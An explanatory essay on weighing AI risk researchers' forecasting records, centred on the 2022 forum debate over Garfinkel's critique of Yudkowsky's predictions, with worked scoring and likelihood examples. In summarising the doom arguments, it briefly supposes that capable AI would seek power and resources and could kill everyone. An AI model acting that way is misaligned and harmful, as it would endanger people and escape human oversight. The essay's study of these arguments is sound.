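# Using AI risk researchers' track records to decide how much to defer to them

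## What deferring means and how the 2022 dispute began

AI risk researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something close to it. Some put the chance at a few per cent, and others think it is nearly certain. Hardly anybody can check every argument behind these estimates, so most people with an opinion took part of it from someone else. One way to choose whom to rely on is to look at people's track records, meaning their past claims and how those turned out. Since 2022 people have argued in public about whether this is a good way to choose. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two web forums whose users have discussed AI risk for many years, and much of it was about the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The same method applies to people who are less worried about AI than he is.

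### Deference and credence

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, describes deferring as adopting someone else's view instead of using one's own or taking the time to form one. He distinguishes two kinds. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis because the doctor knows more is deferring epistemically. A guest who helps a friend cook and cuts the carrots the friend's way, despite thinking another way is better, is deferring to authority. The dispute about AI risk is over epistemic deferring, but Cotton-Barratt warns that people easily confuse the two. For example, a new employee who starts out working from her boss's assumptions may come to believe them.

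Deference comes in degrees. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and a deference weight is the share of influence one person's view gets when somebody combines several views. Suppose a newcomer's own reading suggests a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, and she learns that a well-known researcher says 90%. If she takes a simple weighted average and gives the researcher a weight of one fifth, she gets 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. Eighteen of those 22 points come from the researcher. When an opinion is this extreme, even a small weight on it accounts for most of the result, so the weight given to a single person is worth arguing about. *Epistemic deference*, a short note on Issa Rice's website, points out that a deferential person can instead adopt one expert's view whole, and so end up far from the average of the people around them.

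Some deference is unavoidable for anyone new to the subject. Cotton-Barratt says that for most questions we can find someone who would judge better than we would, given the same facts. Even a newcomer who wants to think everything through alone has to decide what to read first, and taking advice on that is a small act of deference. He recommends epistemic deferring when starting to learn any body of knowledge that has agreed measures of progress, but is less sure what to advise in fields that have not yet settled on such measures. AI risk is plausibly one of those fields, so the newcomers who most need help may struggle to tell who is good at it.

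Deferring also has drawbacks. People who act on other people's views get less practice at testing their own, and they may not notice when they have learned enough to stop deferring. Cotton-Barratt describes an extreme case, deferring with "zero bandwidth", in which someone reads an article, imagines what its author would advise her to do, and does it. Many readers of essays about AI risk are in this position.

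### Grounds for trusting an expert

Philosophers have worked on the choice between rival experts for a long time. The usual starting point in the recent literature is Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, which asks how a novice can justifiably trust one putative expert over another while remaining a novice. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
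2. agreement from other putative experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' past track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, but adds that a practised debater can give much the same impression. Rice's site suggests a more laborious check, choosing a random part of an expert's argument and examining it thoroughly.

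Counting heads is harder than it looks, and Goldman proves why with a little probability theory. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Let H be the disputed claim. If expert X would believe H with probability 0.8 were it true and 0.4 were it false, then learning that X believes H carries a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the odds on H double. Now a second person, Y, agrees. The ratio for the pair is X's ratio times a further factor:

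P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. Even a thousand followers who agree with X only 80% of the time add no evidence if they are just as likely to agree when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake. Cotton-Barratt makes the same complaint about communities in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, because an outsider can't tell how many people reached the view independently.

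Credentials reflect other experts' judgement, so they have the same weakness as head-counts of experts. They are also an awkward guide here because Yudkowsky lacks conventional credentials. Even Ben Garfinkel, who criticises him in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), says there that some people make too much of this.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Money can similarly bias anyone with a stake in an AI company towards favourable conclusions. But Garfinkel notes that people who have spent a long time on AI risk may be a selected group whose average view overstates the danger. Presumably, someone who found the first arguments weak was less likely to stay.

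That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that a novice can use them even if she can't judge claims in the field herself, because a claim can be out of reach at one time and easy to check at another. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. In 2000 only someone with the relevant knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see. An expert who repeatedly gets such things right, especially when there were many possible answers and guessing would fail, has given the novice a reason for trust that she needs no expertise to appreciate. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have access to such a record.

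AI risk fits this model badly in one respect. Anyone can check the eclipse prediction once the date arrives, but nobody would be left to check a correct prediction of human extinction. A thinker's record in this field therefore has to consist of other claims, such as those about the pace or shape of technical progress, and there are often few of these. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on the same forums, calls judging people by past accuracy alone a "black box" method and contrasts it with looking at how they reason. It grants that accuracy is what we ultimately want to assess, but notes that records are sometimes incomplete or do not exist yet.

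### How to score a prediction

Suppose a researcher gives an event a 90% probability of happening by 2020, and it does not happen by then. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The researcher's score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the event had happened, the score would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

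The logarithmic score looks at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which here is 10%, and takes minus its logarithm. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and −log₂(0.1) comes to about 3.3 bits. Lower is again better. The two scores part ways as the forecaster approaches certainty:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
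| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bit |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.3 bits |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.6 bits |
| 99.99% | 1.00 (rounded) | 13.3 bits |

The Brier score can never exceed 1, so a failed prediction gets almost the same penalty whether the forecaster gave it a 99% or a 99.99% probability. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a person who gave 100% to something that didn't happen would get an infinite penalty. Anyone who wants to penalize false near-certainty severely will prefer the logarithmic score.

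We can learn little about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true, from a single failure. One in ten of a perfectly calibrated person's 90% claims will fail on average. Each failure has a Brier score of 0.81 and each success a score of 0.01, so their average score on such claims is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Good forecasting also takes more than calibration. If half the claims on a list come true, a person who answers 50% to every one is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone judge which claims are more likely to be true.

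The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the failed claim counts as evidence about the forecaster. One hypothesis is that the researcher is well calibrated, so 10% of their 90% claims fail. Another is that they are overconfident and 40% of those claims fail. The failure is four times as probable under overconfidence, so a reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now think overconfidence 80% likely. If the claim had come true, the ratio would have been only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favour of good calibration. Failures at high confidence are therefore more informative than successes, provided that the reader has an unbiased sample of both.

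### Two kinds of credence

All of this assumes we know whether a stated probability was a personal credence or an all-things-considered credence. A personal credence is what someone believes on their own reasoning, and an all-things-considered credence is what they believe after allowing for the views of others. A researcher who reaches 90% on her own reasoning, and whose respected colleagues say 10%, might settle on 50% if she gives both sides equal weight. If the event fails to happen, she scores 0.81 if she announced the 90% and 0.25 if she announced the 50%, even though she had the same knowledge and made the same mistake in both cases.

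The first commenter under Garfinkel's post used this distinction against his method. The commenter wrote that judging people by their visible misses favours those who report their all-things-considered credences, which creates a cycle of people deferring to others who are themselves deferring. This is a reasonable objection, but it is weaker if the record includes the times when a lone dissenter turned out to be right, because a dissenter who said 90% then scores 0.01 and the blender scores 0.25.

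When colleagues know something useful, an expert who blends their views with their own usually makes their estimate more accurate. But the blended estimate is less useful to an outsider who is pooling opinions, because it counts the colleagues' views again, and Goldman's argument about followers applies. Emrik, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay, proposes that experts whom others rely on should be very reluctant to move towards their peers, so that their opinions stay independent, while people with high-stakes decisions to make should use every kind of evidence they can get. In practice, people rarely say whether the credence they are reporting is independent or blended.

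### The spring of 2022

Yudkowsky had been writing about advanced technology and its dangers since the 1990s, and the institute that formed around his ideas became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were most responsible for developing and popularising concern about it.

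On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarises his view that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment (making an AI reliably do what its makers intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He argued that people should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. Doubling a chance of one in ten thousand then counts for about as much as doubling a chance of one in a hundred, so improving the odds is worthwhile however low they are. Yudkowsky called this attitude dying with dignity. Because he posted the essay on April Fools' Day, some readers wondered whether he meant it.

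In May, Jotto999 (2022) criticised Yudkowsky's forecasting record in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, comparing him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when, then takes credit whenever the market falls. Yudkowsky had mocked the users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, for slowly moving towards conclusions about AI that he had reached years before. He had also claimed to have come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI would advance. Jotto999 replied that forecasters must register their predictions in advance and word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened. The predictions must also be numerical, so that others can judge calibration, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999 wrote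 that Yudkowsky had no meaningful record by that standard.

Yudkowsky had said he held back because he thought naming particular years was a harmful habit of mind, feared that his spoken probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worried about other people's mental health. Jotto999 found this unconvincing because Yudkowsky regularly told the public that it was doomed, and added that people get better at stating probabilities by practising. Jotto999 credited him with accepting bets on AI, which at least put something at stake. The post first said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, but Jotto999 later changed the word to "implied". Even if the whole complaint is correct, it removes a reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts but is not evidence that they are bad. One commenter agreed that calibration data was lacking but thought the post focused too much on one man,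 since relatively few people in the community had a significant forecasting record.

On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin*, ending any doubt about how seriously to take the April essay. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He argued that a capable enough AGI could kill everyone, so its builders must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, with no survivors to learn from a failure. They can't simply hold off, because the hardware is everywhere and other groups would catch up within a couple of years. A system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop those groups. The builders must also train the system under safe conditions and trust its good behaviour to last under dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred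 years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he would have counted it a success to get a powerful AGI to do its work with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

Some readers worried about how others might be coming to believe this. One commenter on the April essay wrote that if Yudkowsky and MIRI thought doom was the most likely outcome, then he did too, because their reasoning had seemed very good whenever he had been able to examine it. He was openly deferring to them because of their track record. Garfinkel had met people who saw Yudkowsky as almost the only person who could think clearly about alignment. He worried most about newcomers, who tend to defer to famous people and may not know how much the field disagrees. He also feared that needless despair would cause anxiety and lead people to neglect other risks. His evidence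 was a handful of anecdotes, and he stressed that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against too much of it.

Still, the June essay was hard for a newcomer to judge on its merits. It assumes that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal, and that most goals give it reason to seek power and resources. Yudkowsky wrote that readers who do not already see why these things are true need a different introduction. A newcomer who read the essay anyway and was convinced was taking at least those premises on trust.

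## Garfinkel's case against giving Yudkowsky extra weight

Garfinkel, who has worked at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on 19 June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's long June essay. He argued that people estimating AI risk should give Yudkowsky's view no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at length. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, noted that many other experts were also very worried, and did not claim that his own forecasting record was better. He put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

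In a later comment, Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky with the next dozen people a reader might defer to. If those twelve people all say 10% and Yudkowsky says 99%, equal weights give (12 × 10% + 99%) / 13, or about 17%, which is almost seven points higher than if the reader ignored him. Giving Yudkowsky half of the total weight raises the answer to 54.5%. Garfinkel added that readers should allow for a possible upward bias in Yudkowsky's estimates, which would mean lowering the 99% before averaging.

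One commenter thought the discussion focused too much on a single person. The commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and by most accounts gives about the same probability of doom for about the same reasons. Another commenter replied that Soares's agreement is not much independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become director.

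Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's long experience and his part in developing the first arguments about AI risk are obvious reasons to give him more weight than others. But he called Yudkowsky's track record "at best fairly mixed" and said Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel said his examples were cherry-picked and that a fuller list would surely look better. He thought this selection was fair because people already respect Yudkowsky so highly and Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. Garfinkel also saw around a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post, since he had not fully read some of the long pieces he was summarising.

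Five of his six examples are claims about technology or risk:

| Yudkowsky's claim | When | How confidently | Outcome by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and lead to extinction by default | 1999 or earlier | A "guess" at the date, but "virtual certainty" of misuse | The date failed; the technology does not exist, so the rest had no test |
| His team's AI will pass human level between 2005 and 2020 | 2001 | "Only a guess" | Failed |
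| AI progress will be sudden, local and cheap in computing power | 2008 | High, without a number | Open |
| The arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Early 2010s | About 50% for doom, as he recalls it | Open |
| Coherence arguments support the case for AI risk | 2016 | Central to an introductory talk | People dispute the argument, and no event could settle it |

### Nanotechnology by 2010

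In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that molecular nanotechnology would arrive suddenly and soon. This is a proposed way of making things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. He noted that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence they liked and turn it into a protein, and could place single atoms with a fine probe. He remembered a graph that projected control over single atoms by around 2035, but thought recent results were ahead of it. The engineer Eric Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, gave a rough figure of 2013, and Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010".

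Yudkowsky expected that somebody would deliberately misuse a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet. He wrote that humanity would eventually either build a superintelligence or wipe itself out, and he wanted the superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The institute at first set out to build AGI itself.

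The date was wrong. The prediction of extinction is harder to judge because it depended on the technology existing. Rob, a commenter who works at MIRI but was speaking for himself, defended the fear, arguing that machines able to build any structure can build terrible weapons and that some people would destroy the world if they could. He also noted that Yudkowsky may have meant only that some misuse was nearly certain, which is a much weaker claim than near-certain extinction. But he agreed that the date is fair evidence that Yudkowsky tends to expect technologies too early. Drexler was about as wrong, but Rob did not think that repeating Drexler's mistake excused Yudkowsky.

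Another commenter doubted whether the failed forecast should count. If nanotechnology had killed everyone by 2010, nobody would be left to mark the forecast correct, so anyone able to check it will find that it failed. Someone answered with a story about two captives. One tells the other that a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of going off each minute. If he is right, their chance of surviving the first ten minutes is 1 in 1,024. When ten minutes pass without an explosion, the other captive has good reason to doubt him, even though she could never have seen him proved right. The first commenter conceded the point but remained uneasy, because a person who publicly predicts doom can only lose credit for it.

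Most of the argument about this example was about Yudkowsky's age. A commenter whom Garfinkel calls Oli compared using it to digging up somebody's old school essay. Oli said that at school he had believed any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode within the year, and he was confident he could find worse opinions in the youth of every leading figure in the effective altruism movement. Another reader objected that 20 is a normal age for a third-year university student. Oli replied that he had still been at school in Germany at 18 and 19. He and Rob also both thought Yudkowsky had written much of the essay at about 17.

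Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice in the post and did not think 20 was especially young. In his experience, you can tell a good deal about how people will think later from how they think in their early twenties. He also rejected the comparison with a school essay, because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, spend years of their careers on it and talk about being the only person alive who can stop it. He added that the old belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, with AI in place of nanotechnology.

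Rob thought the comparison favoured Yudkowsky, because holding an alarming belief and doing nothing about it is worse than acting on it. Oli said that as a teenager he had spent much of his time fighting state surveillance. He suspected that the main difference was that home schooling had given Yudkowsky practice in doing things on his own. These replies are about character more than accuracy. Years of work on a belief are good evidence that the person really held it, though they don't make the belief any better supported. The evidence of sincerity matters here because a date in an old essay might otherwise be taken for a throwaway remark.

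Another commenter questioned the resemblance between the two beliefs. They argued that someone who works on preventing the end of the world will probably leave only for similar work, so a move from nanotechnology to AI may be weak evidence about temperament. This is a fair point about career choice, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were so extreme both times, which is what bothered Garfinkel.

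### Superhuman AI from a small team

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity", or exceed human abilities, between 2005 and 2020. He thought this would most likely happen around 2008 or 2010. No one had built such an AI by the end of 2020.

Oli pointed out that the same paragraph contains the words "only a guess", and thought the range of years sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss three such ranges in ten, so one miss would be weak evidence. Rob agreed that the original wording was more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still found it overconfident. He thought it was "very dumb" to expect the institute's first untested plan to work, though he did not blame a 21-year-old for trying it.

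The forecast combines a claim about when superhuman AI would arrive with a claim about who would build it. Yudkowsky's defenders have a stronger case on the timing. A sceptical commenter quoted a 1999 forecast in which Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. Another commenter, writing 24 years later, thought this was a good forecast. He or she expected such AI during the 2020s, most likely between 2025 and 2030, and supposed that almost everyone else in 1999 would have given those last years a probability of zero, or 1% if they were unusually thoughtful. If so, being a few years out is a much smaller mistake than being sure it would never happen. The argument depends on such AI arriving when the commenter expects, and on a guess about what other people would have said in 1999.

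The claim about who would build it has no such defence. Garfinkel gave it more space because he thought it showed that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights into AI. One piece of evidence was Flare, a programming language that the institute planned to use for writing a self-improving AI. In its 2001 documentation, the institute promised that Flare would offer concepts never seen before and solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel had not evaluated Flare and was not sure that Yudkowsky wrote the description. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembered finding the premise ludicrous at the time. As far as he could tell, almost no work went into Flare. It is therefore better evidence of how the institute talked about its projects than of how much it committed to them.

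Two technical papers matter more. Yudkowsky described *Coding a Transhuman AI* as the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than people. The other paper is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). By 2005 he was telling would-be programmers that a successor to its theory would save time and let a handful of brilliant people do the job. Garfinkel argued that nobody seems to have built anything significant on either paper, though he admitted that he had only skimmed the first and not properly read the second.

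Gwern thought it unfair to call this work wrong merely because today's leading AI systems come from deep learning, in which engineers train very large networks on huge amounts of data instead of writing out the rules of thought. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky never denied that such methods could work, but said they would be extremely dangerous if they did and preferred designs that could be proven safe. Garfinkel deferred to Gwern's greater knowledge of the old writings, but he had understood Yudkowsky to think that his preferred designs were also more likely to lead to AGI. Rob agreed that Yudkowsky should lose credit for failing to foresee how well deep learning would do, at least compared with Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead work at large AI companies. Yudkowsky later wrote that he no longer thought the 2002 theory was useful for building an AI from scratch.

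### Arguments that may have been too weak

The other examples concern Yudkowsky's confidence in claims that events have not settled. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a small team to make a sudden leap with little computing power. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's writing up to the early 2010s presented the case for AI risk as tight and decisive, when the case still had important gaps and did not justify a credence in doom of around 50%.

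The gap Garfinkel stressed was fast takeoff, a very quick rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky based his conclusion partly on the premises about an AI's goals that he takes for granted in his June 2022 essay, and partly on the premise that AI may well gain ability very rapidly or end up with a very large advantage. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which many readers considered the best statement of the early arguments, also discusses an explosive rise in ability before it discusses an AI's goals.

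Oli replied that the case needs much less speed than this implies, and that it works almost as well if the rise takes a year instead of a week. He granted that the situation would look very different if AI stayed at around human level for five or more years, but he knew of few people who expected that. He put the probability of doom above 50% and thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident.

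Garfinkel's complaint was that 50% was too high given the arguments available at the time, however AI turns out. In a later comment he explained that people who expected a fast takeoff had not yet dealt with many possible reasons for expecting a slow one, and that a number of researchers changed their minds once somebody published those reasons. Rob replied that the original, simple arguments should have been enough for great confidence in a fast takeoff, without the newer debate. He reported that Yudkowsky had found the new arguments obviously invalid and hadn't changed his view at all.

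The last argument on the list is a coherence argument, which starts from the fact that people can lose money by having inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone with an apple prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana. They will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same apple and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is. One might infer from this that a very intelligent AI will have consistent preferences and therefore behave like a maximiser, and that a maximiser of almost anything will seek power and resources.

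But the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function can value. A machine that only hums is maximising a function that ranks humming highest, and it has no use for power. Garfinkel cited a published objection to this use of coherence arguments by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Garfinkel counted Yudkowsky's 2016 talk as another case of Yudkowsky overrating an argument.

Shah then commented that his objection was narrower than Garfinkel's post suggested. He rejected the argument that intelligence leads to maximising and maximising leads to doom, and believed that nearly anyone who spent an hour on the question would agree. But he thought coherence arguments could also be used as evidence that a system good at getting things done will usually have beliefs about the world and separate goals. Since people will build AI to get things done, they may well build it that way, and it would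 then be dangerous if its goals were bad. Shah had some sympathy for this argument, though much less than Yudkowsky seems to have. He thought Yudkowsky's talk would lead most listeners to the bad argument, as similar rhetoric had once led him, but that someone with the better argument in mind might also give such a talk. Oli, who had spent over five hours on the question, likewise denied that Yudkowsky had ever rested his case on the theorem alone. Garfinkel accepted that he hadn't considered this reading and might have to drop the example.

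Garfinkel told readers from the start to disregard any example where they found his criticism unfair. The instruction is honest, but a newcomer can't easily follow it. People use track records to see who was right without judging the arguments themselves. Anyone can see that 2010 passed without molecular nanotechnology, but to see that Yudkowsky overrated an argument, a newcomer must either assess the argument or defer to Garfinkel.

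### Whether Yudkowsky has learned from the misses

Garfinkel's sixth example is how Yudkowsky treats his forecasting record, rather than a prediction. Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these failures, and that he tends to write as though his record were excellent. This made Garfinkel trust Yudkowsky's current judgement less.

Yudkowsky had no time to review the post before it appeared, and other people argued his side in the comments, relying on what he had already written about his youth. He has disowned his work from before 2003, dozens of times according to Oli. Rob cited a series of essays, about 20,000 words long, in which Yudkowsky describes how he changed his mind, with titles such as *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Garfinkel knew of this writing, but he thought it explained why Yudkowsky took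 so long to worry about AI and criticized his early plans for AGI only for ignoring alignment. He was looking for something else, such as a post in which Yudkowsky says that he spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, was wrong, and now makes forecasts differently as a result. Oli offered one passage that he read as this kind of admission, in which Yudkowsky describes a time before he knew about cognitive biases or the value of giving probability distributions, but Oli conceded that the reference was obscure.

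Oli seems right that it matters whether Yudkowsky has disowned a prediction, though some readers thought it didn't, since disowning a prediction does not remove it from a person's record. We would trust Yudkowsky less if he had called the nanotechnology forecast bad luck and said he would make it again on the same evidence. An old error is weaker evidence about a person's present judgement if they have found its cause and changed their method. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky found the right cause, since one could conclude from these episodes that he underestimated the danger of AI or that he is too sure of himself, and those are different lessons.

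Oli was also right that the complaint can apply only to the two clear misses. Yudkowsky still believes his arguments about takeoff and coherence. Critics can say he is wrong, but they can't reasonably expect him to admit errors he doesn't think he made.

### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He now thought that his post did too little to support its central thesis. It assumed, without much argument, that its examples at least offset Yudkowsky's long experience and original contributions. He still believed this, and thought that Yudkowsky's risk estimates should count for no more than those of other established alignment researchers. But he thought he should have either defended the claim or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable the estimates are.

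He also regretted not saying how he had found the examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that each belief had turned out false or, where it was still open, overconfident. Meanwhile he kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. When the April essay attracted attention, he wrote down the cases that first came to mind. He later realised he couldn't show that they were the main beliefs of each period, so he dropped that claim and called the examples cherry-picked.

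His comment nonetheless repeated the phrase "at each stage of his career", and a commenter objected that the two examples that give much evidence, nanotechnology and the early AGI plan, both come from the same very early stage. The best counter to this is the page for would-be programmers, which postdates the 2002 paper and may be from as late as 2005, when Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties. His confidence in building AGI with a tiny team may therefore have outlasted the period he has disowned. After that the pattern is less clear. Rob recalled that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky would probably have expected AGI later than most other people in the movement who worried about it. MIRI usually argued in those years that the risk was high because alignment would take a long time, not because AGI was close.

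Garfinkel stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He took seriously the objection that one could draw up a similar list for any public thinker, but still thought the nanotechnology case was too unusual, and too similar to the present one, to set aside. Some of his critics came close to agreeing. One commenter ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people in the world to defer to on AI risk, but called him overconfident "not just now but historically". The commenter advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's estimates without adopting them, and so to conclude that we are probably doomed but not that the chance is 99%.

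### Whether pioneers make good forecasters

Many of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that he saw the danger before almost anyone else. Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky was nearly alone in the 1990s, and that the organisations now studying AI safety would not exist without him. On this view, if critics count it against him that some researchers have moved away from his exact scenario, they must also credit him for the far larger shift that brought those researchers into the field.

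Garfinkel replied with an analogy. Suppose someone said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but these stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. Their move in the alarmist's direction doesn't show that the alarmist was better calibrated. To use made-up numbers, suppose the true chance was 5% and most people had said 1% before the invasion. The expected Brier score of the 1% forecast is 0.05 × 0.99² + 0.95 × 0.01², or about 0.049. The 50% forecast scores 0.25, about five times as bad, even though everyone else had to move towards it to reach the truth. If the true chance was 60%, the alarmist would have been far closer than everyone else. Movement in someone's direction shows that others were too low, but we can't tell whether that person was too high without knowing where the right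 answer lies.

Garfinkel argued more generally that a theory's pioneer is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. His examples were the first person to take seriously the theory that covid came from a laboratory and the late physicist who invented the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject for longer than others, so Garfinkel would defer to them somewhat more, other things being equal. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early because they ran ahead of the evidence. We have also seen less evidence that they are willing to change their minds than we have for people who started out dismissive. He gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, who long dismissed worries about AI in public, later accepted them, and published an analysis of why he had been slow.

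Commenters also disagreed about who the pioneer was. Gwern regarded Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as largely Yudkowsky's ideas published under an Oxford academic's name. Another commenter had found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky favoured letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that a system could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. That idea later became one of the main premises of Yudkowsky's own case.

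The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader objection, that people should defer to others mainly on which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker but denied that this makes his probability estimates unusually good. He also denied that Yudkowsky's influence on the world should affect how much people defer to him. He considered a case in which Yudkowsky wrote everything he has written but published none of it, and a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have influenced no one, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate, so Garfinkel saw no reason to defer to him less.

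One commenter thought that this left out beliefs about what is important, which are among those we most want to assess. People reveal these beliefs by what they choose to work on. In the story of the storm, Yudkowsky never judged his ideas worth publishing, so he gets no credit for being right about it. In reality, he spent decades on a problem that nearly everyone ignored and that many capable people now think is serious. This is a good reason to listen when he says that something neglected deserves attention.

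Yudkowsky's early warning about AI is a weaker reason to accept his probability of doom. Another commenter observed that someone who tends to expect catastrophe will spend more time looking for possible catastrophes, and so is more likely to find a real one that others have missed. Such a person may even rank the dangers correctly while overestimating the probability of each. This bias could explain both Yudkowsky's early warning about AI and his mistake about nanotechnology.

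## Counting all of someone's predictions instead of chosen ones

Garfinkel picked his examples because they looked bad, and he said so. To see how much such picking can weaken the evidence, suppose first that a reader picks at random. A thinker has made many claims with 90% confidence. If the thinker is calibrated, 10% of them will fail, and if the thinker is overconfident, half will. The reader draws two claims at random and finds that both failed. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the thinker is overconfident and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the thinker is calibrated. The likelihood ratio is 25 to 1, so a reader who began undecided should now be 96% sure that the thinker is overconfident.

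Now suppose instead that a critic goes through twenty of the claims looking for failures and shows the reader two. What matters is how likely the critic was to find at least two. For a calibrated thinker, we subtract the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 = 0.61

An overconfident thinker would almost certainly have at least two failures, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.61, or 1.6 to 1. The undecided reader should move only to 62% confidence that the thinker is overconfident. If the critic had fifty claims to choose from, a calibrated thinker would have at least two failures 97% of the time, so the two examples would be almost no evidence of overconfidence. Prolific writers are therefore easy to attack this way, and just as easy to praise, since nearly anyone who has made twenty claims has two successes to show.

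The calculation treats the claims as independent and all failures as equally bad. The nanotechnology forecast may be worse than most people's failures, but we could only tell by searching other people's records as thoroughly as Garfinkel searched Yudkowsky's.

The reader also needs to know how the other eighteen claims turned out. If we count all twenty, the evidence can point strongly either way:

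| Failures among all twenty claims | What the count favours |
|---|---|
| 2 | Calibrated, by about 1,600 to 1 |
| 5 | Calibrated, by about 2 to 1 |
| 6 | Overconfident, by about 4 to 1 |
| 10 | Overconfident, by about 27,000 to 1 |

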